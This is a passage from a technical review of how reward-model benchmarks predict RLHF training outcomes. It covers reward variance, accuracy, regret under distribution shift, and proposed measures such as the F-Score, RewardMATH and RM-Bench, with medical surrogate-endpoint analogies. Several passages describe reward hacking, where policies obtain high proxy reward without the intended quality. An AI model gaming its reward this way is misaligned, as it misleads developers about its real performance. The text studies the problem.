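They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This left the order of the answers unchanged, so the model was perfectly accurate, but it had low reward variance.

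| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

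The team first rescaled each reward model so that its scores over all prompts and answers had a standard deviation of 1. A variance of 0.630 therefore means that roughly 63% of the total variance came from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest came from differences between prompts, and a policy can't learn from those which answer to prefer.

After one epoch, defined as a pass over half of the training prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy, −0.51 with off-policy accuracy and 0.94 with a measure that averaged variance and accuracy. The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models raised it faster than training on ArmoRM directly. In longer runs, the gold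 reward levelled off sooner with the trained reward models than with ArmoRM, and sometimes fell.

The correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the team built to make the point. Among the other five, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation above 0.99, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. The sixth gave almost no guidance on half of its prompts, so its slow progress isn't surprising. The comparison with unaltered ArmoRM is better evidence that a perfectly accurate reward can be a slow teacher.

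Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, and reward variance alone became a much weaker predictor of the gain in gold reward:

| Setting | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
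| Pythia-1B, another gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, another way of rescaling rewards | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Variance better predicted how fast the reward used for training rose, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98. This fits the theory that variance governs the speed of training and accuracy helps determine whether the policy moves in the right direction. In the setting where even the combined measure did poorly, the five trained reward models had similar variances, so variance could explain little of the difference in their results.

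### Four public reward models

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six policies with each of four reward models that other developers had released, none altered to have low variance. The table shows the gain in gold reward after two epochs, or one full pass through the prompts, averaged over three runs. "Instruct" marks policies that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

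| Reward model (RewardBench score) | Pythia-1B | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-1B | Llama-3B | Llama-1B Instruct | Llama-3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | 0.148 | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.124 | 0.099 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | 0.176 | 0.140 | 0.280 | 0.248 | 0.105 | 0.096 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | 0.173 | 0.131 | 0.320 | 0.248 | 0.097 | 0.091 |
| RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.274 | 0.243 | 0.101 | 0.094 |

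The best reward model did depend on the policy, consistent with the theorem, but the benchmark was still a fairly good guide. Its top scorer gave the best result for four of the six policies, though the differences for Llama-3B Instruct are small enough to be chance. For the other two policies, the top scorer's gains were 16% and 13% below the best available. The training algorithm also mattered. When the team trained Pythia-1B with GRPO instead of RLOO, the benchmark's top scorer gave the smallest gain of the four reward models, 0.067 compared with 0.131 for the best.

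High reward variance isn't enough to make a reward model a good teacher. For all six policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it never produced the largest gain in gold reward, and for four of the policies it produced the smallest. It was also the least accurate of the four reward models on the policies' own answers.

All four reward models had lower variance on the Instruct policies than on the others. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, for example, had a variance of 0.53 on Pythia-1B and 0.32 on Llama-1B Instruct. This may be because a policy with more training writes answers of more even quality, which are harder to tell apart. If so, a reward model's variance could shrink as the policy improves.

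### Can rescaling fix low variance?

Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the reward variance by 100. But training estimates the gradient from samples, and scaling up the rewards increases the noise in that estimate by the same factor as the signal. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling the rewards didn't change their results.

GRPO commonly divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation within a group of sampled answers. In the three-answer example, 85% of groups of eight answers from the strong policy would contain no poor answer. In a group with only good and middling answers, the division would make model 2's gap of 0.1 count as much as model 1's gap of 1.9, so model 2 would train the policy almost as well as model 1.

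This works only if the small gap is real. If model 2's scores contained random errors of about 0.1, the division would enlarge those too. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the policy's answers when the rewards came from a learned Bradley–Terry model, but made little difference when the rewards were noise-free.

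### Reward errors that help

In April 2026, Shang and colleagues, including Razin, found that some mistakes in a reward model hardly matter. If a reward model gives an answer the wrong score, but that score is still below the average for the policy's answers, training will usually not make the answer more likely. Mistakes on answers that the policy almost never writes also have little effect at first. Both kinds of mistake can lower pairwise accuracy as much as any other.

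Other mistakes speed up training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. By the formula for the simplified policy, the push towards the best answer is 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, while the push towards the mediocre one is 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37. The policy therefore comes to write the mediocre answer almost every time, at which point the reward variance is close to zero and progress stalls.

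If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the best answer scores above average, and the policy moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues proved that the time this error saves can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof treats the answers as unrelated. If the mediocre and best answers are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other, so the mediocre answer may not be an obstacle.

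A similar effect occurred with rewards from automatic checks. Each prompt asked a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to meet two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints could teach both. But in some cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

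### Low average error and high regret

A reward model that teaches quickly may move the policy to answers on which nobody has tested the reward model, while a slower one leaves the policy close to where it started. Lukas Fluri and colleagues conclude in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that low training error does not guarantee low regret. A reward model can be nearly right on average and still produce a policy much worse than the best available, because training moves the policy to answers that were rare in the test data.

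Suppose a reward model scores 99% of the starting policy's answers correctly and overrates the other 1% by one point. Its average squared error is 0.01. If training produces a policy that writes only answers from that 1%, the reward model overrates every answer by one point.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed the same mechanism for methods that choose among a fixed policy's answers. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared error on the starting policy's answers, the average error on another policy's answers can be as large as

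$$\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C$ measures how much more probable the new policy's answers have become, averaged over those answers. In the example, $C$ is 100, which gives the full one-point error. Huang and colleagues also proved that when the best answers are rare in the starting policy, no selection method can guarantee a regret much below this level. The average error simply doesn't reveal whether the reward model is right about the rare answers.

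Best-of-N is therefore safe from low variance, but it can still select overrated answers unless the reward model is perfectly accurate. Sampling more answers raises the chance of including a good one, but also of including a badly overrated one. Huang and colleagues derived a regret bound in which the first effect contributes a term that shrinks roughly as $1/N$, while the second contributes a term that grows as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as N increased. They also proposed a selection rule that limits how strongly a high score can favour an answer, and its performance held up as N grew.

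If a reward model's scores correlate with true quality on the starting policy's answers, that does not guarantee that optimising the scores will improve the policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as the case where a proxy reward correlates with true reward under the starting policy, but optimising the proxy leads to a policy worse than the starting one. In its traffic example, higher average speed went with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving, but a policy that maximised average speed did worse on the true objective than ordinary drivers.

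Razin and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their experiments. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's answers but not on the policy's own were poor teachers and tended to cause reward hacking.

### How these failures compare with medical ones

Low reward variance resembles a treatment whose effect on the surrogate is too small to help patients. This may be why leucovorin shrank bowel tumours without prolonging survival. Leucovorin's effect on the surrogate looked impressive, however, whereas low reward variance makes the training reward rise slowly. The developer can therefore see the problem during the run, and longer training may partly make up for it.

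Some reward errors speed up training without improving a benchmark score. The closest medical match is interferon gamma, which prevented infections without improving the laboratory test. That test apparently did not measure the way interferon worked, whereas a helpful reward error can show up in a benchmark and be wrongly counted as a fault.

A reward model that trains one policy well may not do the same for a policy with a different starting point. A developer who reuses it on a new policy is making an assumption partly like the one doctors made when they prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs beyond the severe cases. The developer can sample answers from the new policy and measure the reward variance before training, but cardiologists had no such check and needed a trial that counted deaths.

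The move to rare answers is more like the case of sodium fluoride, which produced bone whose density was a poor guide to its strength. The danger is greater with reward models because training selects for answers that the reward model overrates, whereas fluoride did not select for bone whose strength the scan overestimated. Harder optimisation can therefore make the mismatch worse.

A benchmark may lack the answers on which a reward model does worst, and clinical trials can have a similar gap in their data. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* discusses a breast cancer trial in which everolimus delayed progression by 6.5 months but didn't improve survival. One possible explanation is that frailer patients, or those with more aggressive cancers, left the analysis early because of side effects, which made the drug look better than it was. Investigators often can't find out what happened to patients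 who dropped out, but a developer can sample the missing answers from a trained policy and have people judge them.

In reward hacking, a policy gets a high score from the reward model without the quality that the score should indicate. This is more like a drug that interferes with a glucose test than like rosiglitazone, which caused harm but, as Ciani and colleagues report, did lower blood glucose.

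Finally, Buyse and colleagues point out that doctors may change a patient's treatment in response to the surrogate, which can hide a difference between two drugs. Similarly, developers may adjust the settings or stop early when a training run goes badly, which can make a poor reward model look nearly as good as a better one. This may have happened in the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues. Developers can fix the settings and the length of training in advance to keep the comparison fair, whereas doctors can't ethically withhold further treatment for that purpose.

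## Do other measures predict training outcomes better?

Several teams have proposed replacements for plain accuracy, and most report that theirs predicts downstream performance better. Some proposals make small adjustments, such as scoring a reward model on one of its weaker categories, ranking more answers per prompt, or combining accuracy with reward variance. These improved prediction in the experiments that introduced them. Other proposals change the test by checking a judge's reasons, adding more wrong answers, controlling for style, or building the benchmark around a single purpose. The evidence for each proposal comes from 4 to 20 reward models, and some teams tested their measure on the same training runs they used to develop it.

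### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

A generative reward model writes an explanation with its verdict, so researchers can check both. *R-Align*, from February 2026, gives the example of someone whose presentation went badly. One answer is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is clinical. The reward model might choose the sympathetic answer because it is kind or because it has bullet points. Either way the verdict is correct and accuracy is the same, but a model that rewards bullet points may train the policy to write lists.

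The team noticed the problem when comparing two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, they scored 74.1% and 74.7%. The team then used PPO to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, against each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's test results kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

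To score the reasons, the team had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, based on the correct verdict or on human reviewers' comments. Gemini then checked whether the judge's explanation contained the decisive points of the reference. The F-Score is the share of all pairs on which the judge gives the right verdict for reasons that pass this check:

$$\text{F-Score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - s)$$

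where $s$ is the share of correct verdicts with faulty reasons. On HelpSteer3, $s$ was 40% for Qwen3-14B and 59% for RRM-32B, so their F-Scores were 44.5% and 30.6%.

F-Scores on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.947 with the policies' average results on eight tests, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. But these figures come from only seven judges and one starting policy, and one of the seven is RRM-32B, whose failure prompted the team to devise the measure. The table compares the published correlations with those calculated from the published scores of the other six judges.

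| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | F-Score, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | F-Score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The F-Score still predicts better when RRM-32B is excluded, but by a much smaller margin. A measure that can predict a collapse is useful, but the collapse that inspired the F-Score isn't independent evidence that it can.

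The team also trained two of the six remaining judges to give reasons that pass a similar check, and these two led to the best policies. Among the other four, accuracy was the better predictor on all three benchmarks, but their policies' averages differ by less than two points, which could be chance. The results therefore support training judges to reason well more than they support using the F-Score to choose among judges from different developers.

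The F-Score also depends on what Gemini 3 Pro rates as a good reason, because it wrote the references and did the marking. It is therefore unsurprising that Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share of faulty reasons on all three benchmarks. Human annotators mostly agreed with its marking, but they checked only 53 explanations, all from one judge. Classic reward models give no reasons, so they can't have an F-Score.

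### One right answer against nine wrong ones

For classic reward models, the simplest change is to choose better test answers. In the mathematics part of the original RewardBench, people wrote the correct solutions and a version of GPT-4 without preference training wrote the wrong ones. People skip steps, so their solutions are shorter. A reward model could do well on these pairs just by favouring short solutions.

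*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* introduced RewardMATH in 2024 to fix this. Each problem has one correct solution, which GPT-4 has rewritten in step-by-step form, and nine wrong solutions from various models. The reward model must score the correct solution above all nine, so random guessing succeeds 10% of the time. A softer version of the score gives partial credit based on the correct solution's rank.

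According to *AceMath* (2024), accuracy on the RewardBench problems had passed 95%, but most reward models scored about 30% or lower on the new test, RewardMATH. Most general-purpose language models scored close to zero as judges because they gave right and wrong solutions the same score.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 reward models on both kinds of comparison. They also used the reward models to choose among 64 answers from a small mathematics model, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, and trained that policy with ten of them using PPO. Four examples show how far the two tests can disagree:

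| Reward model | RewardBench comparison | RewardMATH comparison | Problems solved with best-of-64 | Problems solved after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant Pythia 1.4B | 95.1% | 7.0% | 26.2% | 26.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 20.1% | 39.4% | 28.8% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 94.9% | 37.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 30.2% |

The RewardBench comparison put the most useful of these four reward models last, while the RewardMATH comparison put all four in the right order.

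However, RewardMATH may partly measure how good a model is at mathematics. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) tested eight open language models as evaluators without training them for the task. Their RewardMATH scores had a correlation of 0.83 with their own scores on a mathematics test. A reward model built from a strong mathematics model may therefore score well on RewardMATH and train policies well in mathematics because of the same underlying ability. To show that RewardMATH adds information, a study would have to test whether it predicts training outcomes better than the underlying model's mathematics score does.

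### Substance against style

Length is only one feature of an answer that can mislead a reward model. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48. Changing one word, "superposition" to "entanglement", made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

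The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on chat, coding, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. Hard accuracy is the average accuracy on the three comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy covers the three in which the styles match, and easy accuracy covers the three in which the right answer is more elaborate.

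Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall average in 2024. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Its accuracy on hard mathematics comparisons was only 28.4%, so it usually preferred the wrong solution when it looked more thorough.

To check whether the benchmark predicts training results, Liu and colleagues used four reward models from Ai2, each trained on a different preference dataset, and the four policies that Ai2 had trained against them with PPO. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.55 with the policies' results in mathematics, coding and safety (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, which would be the four reward models counted once for each subject. Each policy's three results come from the same training run and so are not independent, which means the p-value makes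 the evidence look stronger than it is.

The comparison also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for coding. The stated reason is that code answers usually share a style. That is plausible, but choosing freely among several versions of a score makes it easier to find one that correlates with training outcomes.

The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues included five of the reward models in RM-Bench's top 20, so it provides a small test on a different policy and training method. Among these five, the model with the highest hard accuracy, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (56.1%), produced the policy with the lowest Arena Score, while the model with the lowest, InternLM2-7B-Reward (45.1%), produced the policy with the highest Arena Score. Five reward models are too few to settle the question. The users who voted may also favour detailed, well-formatted answers, and a developer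 who wants to please such users may gain little from a reward model that ignores style.

### Sixteen designs and a measure of over-optimisation

Kim and colleagues compared the RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardMATH designs with 13 others on the same 500 mathematics problems. The designs differ in who wrote the answers, how many right and wrong answers each problem has, and how the score is calculated. Under strict scoring, a reward model succeeds on a problem only if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, while averaged scoring counts each pair of a right and a wrong answer separately.

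Kim and colleagues worried that a design chosen to predict one training method might fail for another. They therefore judged the designs mainly by how well they tracked over-optimisation. For each problem, a policy wrote 1,024 answers. The team plotted how the quality of the selected answer changed as the number of candidates grew, once with a perfect selector and once with the reward model. They fitted both curves with Gao and colleagues' best-of-N formula and calculated the degree of over-optimisation:

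$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f$ is the curve for perfect selection, $g$ is the curve for the reward model, $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $k$ is the largest value measured. If the area under $f$ is 2 and the area between the curves is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 0.25. $\gamma$ is 0 for a reward model that selects perfectly and 1 for one that brings no improvement. On the mathematics policy, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 across the 14 reward models.

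Despite its name, $\gamma$ measures any shortfall from perfect selection. A reward model that brings a small, steady gain can have the same $\gamma$ as one that brings a large gain and then loses it.

Calculating $\gamma$ for one reward model requires scoring more than 500,000 answers, so a benchmark that correlated with it but required less computation would be useful. That benchmark would be a surrogate for another surrogate. Kim and colleagues found that $\gamma$ predicted the results of best-of-64 and PPO well. But the best-of-64 result on these problems is almost a point on the curve used to calculate $\gamma$, so that correlation has to be high, much as metastasis-free survival has to correlate with survival because it counts deaths. The correlation with PPO is better evidence that $\gamma$ predicts training outcomes.

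The table shows five of the designs. Each figure is a squared correlation ($r^2$), so 0.83 corresponds to a correlation of 0.91. The PPO columns are derived from the published scores of the ten reward models used to train MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and the nine used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Scoring | $\gamma$, Mistral | PPO, Mistral | PPO, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
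| 1, written by a person (as in RewardBench) | 1, from GPT-4 without preference training | one pair | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 styles from GPT-4o (as in RM-Bench) | 3 styles from GPT-4o | averaged | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o (as in RewardMATH) | 9, from various models | strict | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 3, from various models | 3, from various models | strict | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
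| 3, from various models | 3, from various models | averaged | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Taking the answers from many models improved prediction. When all the wrong answers came from one model, the $r^2$ with $\gamma$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 across four source models. With one wrong answer drawn at random from a pool of models, it was 0.82, and a second random draw gave the same value. The RM-Bench design did worse, possibly because rewriting one answer in several styles added little variety.

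The last two rows use the same answers and differ only in scoring. Strict scoring tracked $\gamma$ more closely but predicted PPO results less well. Kim and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law and warn against designing a benchmark to match $\gamma$ as closely as possible. Their explanation is that best-of-N, which $\gamma$ is based on, needs the right answer to be ranked first, while PPO depends more on a stable learning signal than on a strict ranking.

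The warning is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. After PPO, the ten Mistral policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the 500 problems, a range of 21 problems, so a few lucky answers could change the order of the best designs. Averaged scoring also did better with the Llama policy, but by less, and seven of the nine reward models in that experiment were also in the Mistral experiment. The gap between these designs and RewardBench's is far larger and appears with both policies.

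All these figures come from problems that served both as the benchmark and as the final test. Kim and colleagues therefore tried the design with averaged scoring and three right and three wrong answers on two new subjects, coding and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16. In coding, where they used different problems for the benchmark and the final test, the design predicted the results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench. In safety, its rank correlation with the results was above 0.6, while RM-Bench's was strongly negative. The safety result is less convincing because GPT-4o-mini both sorted the benchmark's answers into right and wrong and judged the final ones.

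### Benchmarks built for one purpose

Many uses of language models, unlike mathematics problems, don't have correct answers. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark for ten cultures, each with its own language. Its 8,576 prompts cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. For each prompt, the reward model must pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four. The wrong answers come from models given notes about a different culture.

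In September 2025, the team reported two checks of how well benchmark scores predict results on three existing tests of cultural knowledge. One check used 20 reward models for best-of-16 sampling with several policies, and the other used 17 to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with GRPO. In both, CARB scores predicted the results much better than scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench into other languages. After GRPO training, the $r^2$ was above 0.6 for CARB and below 0.1 for M-RewardBench.

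Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy as Zhang and colleagues, with the same number of reward models, and found hardly any relationship between scores and results once they excluded the poor reward models. The two studies used different training methods, prompts and final tests, so they don't contradict each other. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately included reward models with widely varying scores, so a few poor ones may account for much of the high $r^2$. A developer choosing among good reward models would need to know how well CARB distinguishes between them.

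GPT-4o turned cultural facts into questions for the benchmark, translated prompts and checked the finished benchmark. It also graded the policies' answers on two of the three final tests. The third test has fixed answers, which limits the overlap between benchmark and outcome.

Another experiment suggests why CARB might predict training results. Zhang and colleagues edited 300 answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. Rewards from the models with the highest CARB scores changed most when an edit altered the cultural fact. Rewards from lower-scoring models changed more when an edit rephrased the answer, switched its language, or removed a country's name or similar label. A policy could raise its reward from the lower-scoring models by changing these surface features.

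Personalized RewardBench, from April 2026, has a weaker result than its summary suggests. Ma and colleagues compared only six reward models. Benchmark scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results. Both are higher than the 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalisation benchmarks, but about a quarter of random orderings of six models would give a correlation of at least 0.37.

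The team also reports scores of 0.92 and 0.93 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives most weight to the top of the list. The benchmark identified the best of the six reward models, InternLM2-7B, in both experiments. But with the weights the team used, a ranking with the right winner and the other five in reverse order would still score 0.90. The least accurate of the six came second in both experiments.

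The PPO runs were also unstable. Ma and colleagues trained a policy with only 0.5 billion parameters and no KL penalty, and two of the six resulting policies were worse on average than the untrained one. Another scored 0.36 on questions about lifestyle but 0.02 on questions about society, compared with about 0.14 on each before training. The narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject, don't account for the small number of reward models or the variation between training runs.

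### Choosing and testing a measure on the same runs

Trying many measures and reporting the best one overstates its correlation with training outcomes. If someone compares 16 useless measures, unrelated to one another, on ten training runs, the best will typically have a correlation of about 0.57 with the results by luck alone, or an $r^2$ of about a third. On a new set of runs, its expected correlation would be zero.

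Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs on ten PPO runs. Luck can't account for most of their result, because their best design had an $r^2$ of 0.83 and many of the designs share answers or scoring rules, which leaves fewer independent chances of a lucky match. Luck could more easily explain why one good design did better than another. The same caution applies to the best category score in PPE.

In a fair test, the measure is chosen first and then tried on new reward models and a new policy, preferably with another training method. The coding experiment by Kim and colleagues partly meets this standard because they had already chosen the design on mathematics problems. But it used best-of-16, for which ordinary benchmarks can already work well, and reused nine of the same reward models. The bowel cancer trials showed that even a very high correlation needs checking again when treatments change.

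New training runs don't help if the same bias affects both the measure and the outcome. A language model biased towards confident, well-organised answers may give high scores to reward models with the same bias, and then to the policies trained with them. One way to look for this problem is to separate outcomes that a language model grades from those that a program can check.

The published results of *R-Align* allow such a comparison for the six judges other than RRM-32B. Three of the eight final tests cover general conversation, and language models usually grade them. The other five cover mathematics, science, coding and exact instructions, and a program can check the answers. The F-Score on HelpSteer3 correlates at 0.84 with the average result on the conversation tests, but at only 0.32 with the average on the other five. On those five tests, all six trained policies averaged slightly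 lower than the policy before training.

Shared taste isn't the only possible reason. The training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, so the policies should improve mainly in conversation, where a better judge can make more difference. If people compared the six policies' answers without knowing which judge had trained each one, the results would help separate the two explanations.

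## How much does a published correlation allow one to conclude?

Across nine reward models, the highest correlation that Frick and colleagues found between a benchmark measure and the votes on their trained policies was 0.80. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 for best-of-16 across 113 reward models. The first figure is far less certain, because another nine reward models could easily have given a very different result.

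A 95% confidence interval shows how different. The standard method, devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts a correlation $r$ into

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ reward models. For 0.80 and nine reward models, $z$ is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.41, so the interval for $z$ runs from 0.30 to 1.90. Converted back, that is a correlation anywhere from 0.29 to 0.96. Neither team published such intervals with its headline figures, but they are easy to calculate:

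| Result | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, best measure | 9 | 0.80 | 0.29 to 0.96 |
| PPE, accuracy on human votes | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| PPE, accuracy on human votes, without the two Athene models | 7 | 0.28 | −0.60 to 0.85 |
| RewardBench 2, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The true uncertainty is larger. The 0.80 is the highest correlation from several ways of combining category scores, and the formula doesn't account for that selection. The formula also assumes that the reward models are independent. Malik and colleagues trained many of the 113 themselves in batches, varying the starting model, data and training settings, and closely related models tend to perform similarly. If the 113 carried only as much information as 30 unrelated reward models, the interval would widen to between 0.74 and 0.94.

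The best-of-16 result is strong evidence of a close relationship. It would narrowly miss the strictest medical standard, that of the German assessment body IQWiG, which requires the whole confidence interval to lie above 0.85. The PPE result shows only that the relationship is probably positive.

### The effect of a narrow range

A correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ. Suppose that the line relating benchmark score to downstream performance, and the scatter around it, are the same everywhere. If a developer looks only at reward models whose scores have $u$ times the original standard deviation, the correlation among them will be

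$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.87 falls to 0.66 when the spread of benchmark scores is halved, and to 0.40 when it is cut to a quarter, even if the benchmark's prediction error stays the same. This matters because developers usually choose among the top-scoring reward models, whose scores are close together. The ten highest scores on the first RewardBench 2 leaderboard all lay between 76.5 and 84.1.

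The PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues shows the effect in real data. Twelve of their reward models shared the policy's lineage and had learned from familiar prompts, so they differed mainly in quality. Their published scores give these correlations:

| Reward models | Benchmark scores | Score and PPO result | Score and best-of-16 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 6.1–68.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
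| Without the three poor scorers | 49.8–68.5 | −0.26 | 0.71 |
| Without the next lowest as well | 55.5–68.5 | −0.22 | 0.35 |

Removing the three poor scorers cuts the standard deviation of the benchmark scores from 19 to 6. By the formula, that alone should lower the best-of-16 correlation from 0.93 to about 0.60, and the actual figure is somewhat higher. For PPO, the formula predicts a fall from 0.88 to about 0.50, but the actual correlation is −0.26. The narrower range therefore accounts for the weaker best-of-16 correlation but probably not for all of the change in PPO, where the slope itself seems to be flatter among the higher-scoring reward models. This is hard to establish with only nine reward models, since the confidence interval for the PPO correlation runs from −0.79 to 0.49 and only just excludes the predicted 0.50.

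The last row is a warning about small samples. Dropping a single reward model, the one that scored 49.8, halves the best-of-16 correlation.

### Noise in votes and in training

The published intervals suggest that noise in the votes explains little of why PPE's correlations are modest. Each Arena Score has a margin of about 9 points either way, which corresponds to a variance of about 22. The variance across the nine scores is about 304, so voting noise accounts for only about 7% of it. Correcting for the noise would raise the correlation only from 0.77 to 0.80, so collecting more votes would have helped little.

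Frick and colleagues trained only one policy with each reward model, so their results can't be used to estimate how much scores vary between training runs. If repeating the training typically changed a policy's Arena Score by 5 points, the corrected correlation would be 0.84; if it changed the score by 10 points, the correlation would be close to 1. The nine results are therefore compatible with both a fairly good benchmark and a nearly perfect one whose measured correlation is lowered by variation in training.

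Two of Malik and colleagues' PPO policies scored 0.8 points apart, although their reward models had the same listed settings. This gap implies that single PPO results vary with a standard deviation of about 0.6, but one pair is a poor basis for an estimate.

### How much a choice can lose

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty in a correlation, not how much quality a developer might lose by making a choice based on the benchmark. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates that loss for simulators, translation metrics, reward models and other stand-ins for expensive results. The title refers to tornado forecasts from 1884 that were 96.6% correct, although always forecasting "no tornado" would have been 98.2% correct.

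In Viola's analysis, someone scores $K$ candidates with an evaluator and picks the one with the highest score. Regret is how far the chosen candidate falls short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee for a given correlation is the largest regret that any evaluator with that correlation could cause. Viola calls the guarantee vacuous when it equals the largest possible regret, because the correlation then guarantees nothing.

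The argument treats the unexplained variation as a budget for mistakes:

1. A correlation of $r$ leaves a share $1 - r^2$ of the variation in real quality unexplained.
2. On a scale from 0 to 1, the squared deviations of $K$ candidates from their average add up to at most $K/4$. The budget is therefore at most $K(1-r^2)/4$.
3. Suppose the evaluator picks a candidate that is worse than the best one by $g$. Its scores must then put the two at least level. The cheapest way is to move each of them by $g/2$, which uses $g^2/2$ of the budget.
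4. So $g^2/2$ can't exceed $K(1-r^2)/4$, and the loss is at most $\sqrt{K(1-r^2)/2}$.

Each additional candidate increases the total error that a given correlation allows, but one bad pick adds no more error than before. A correlation over many candidates can therefore be high even if the evaluator is wrong about the top candidate, the only one that matters.

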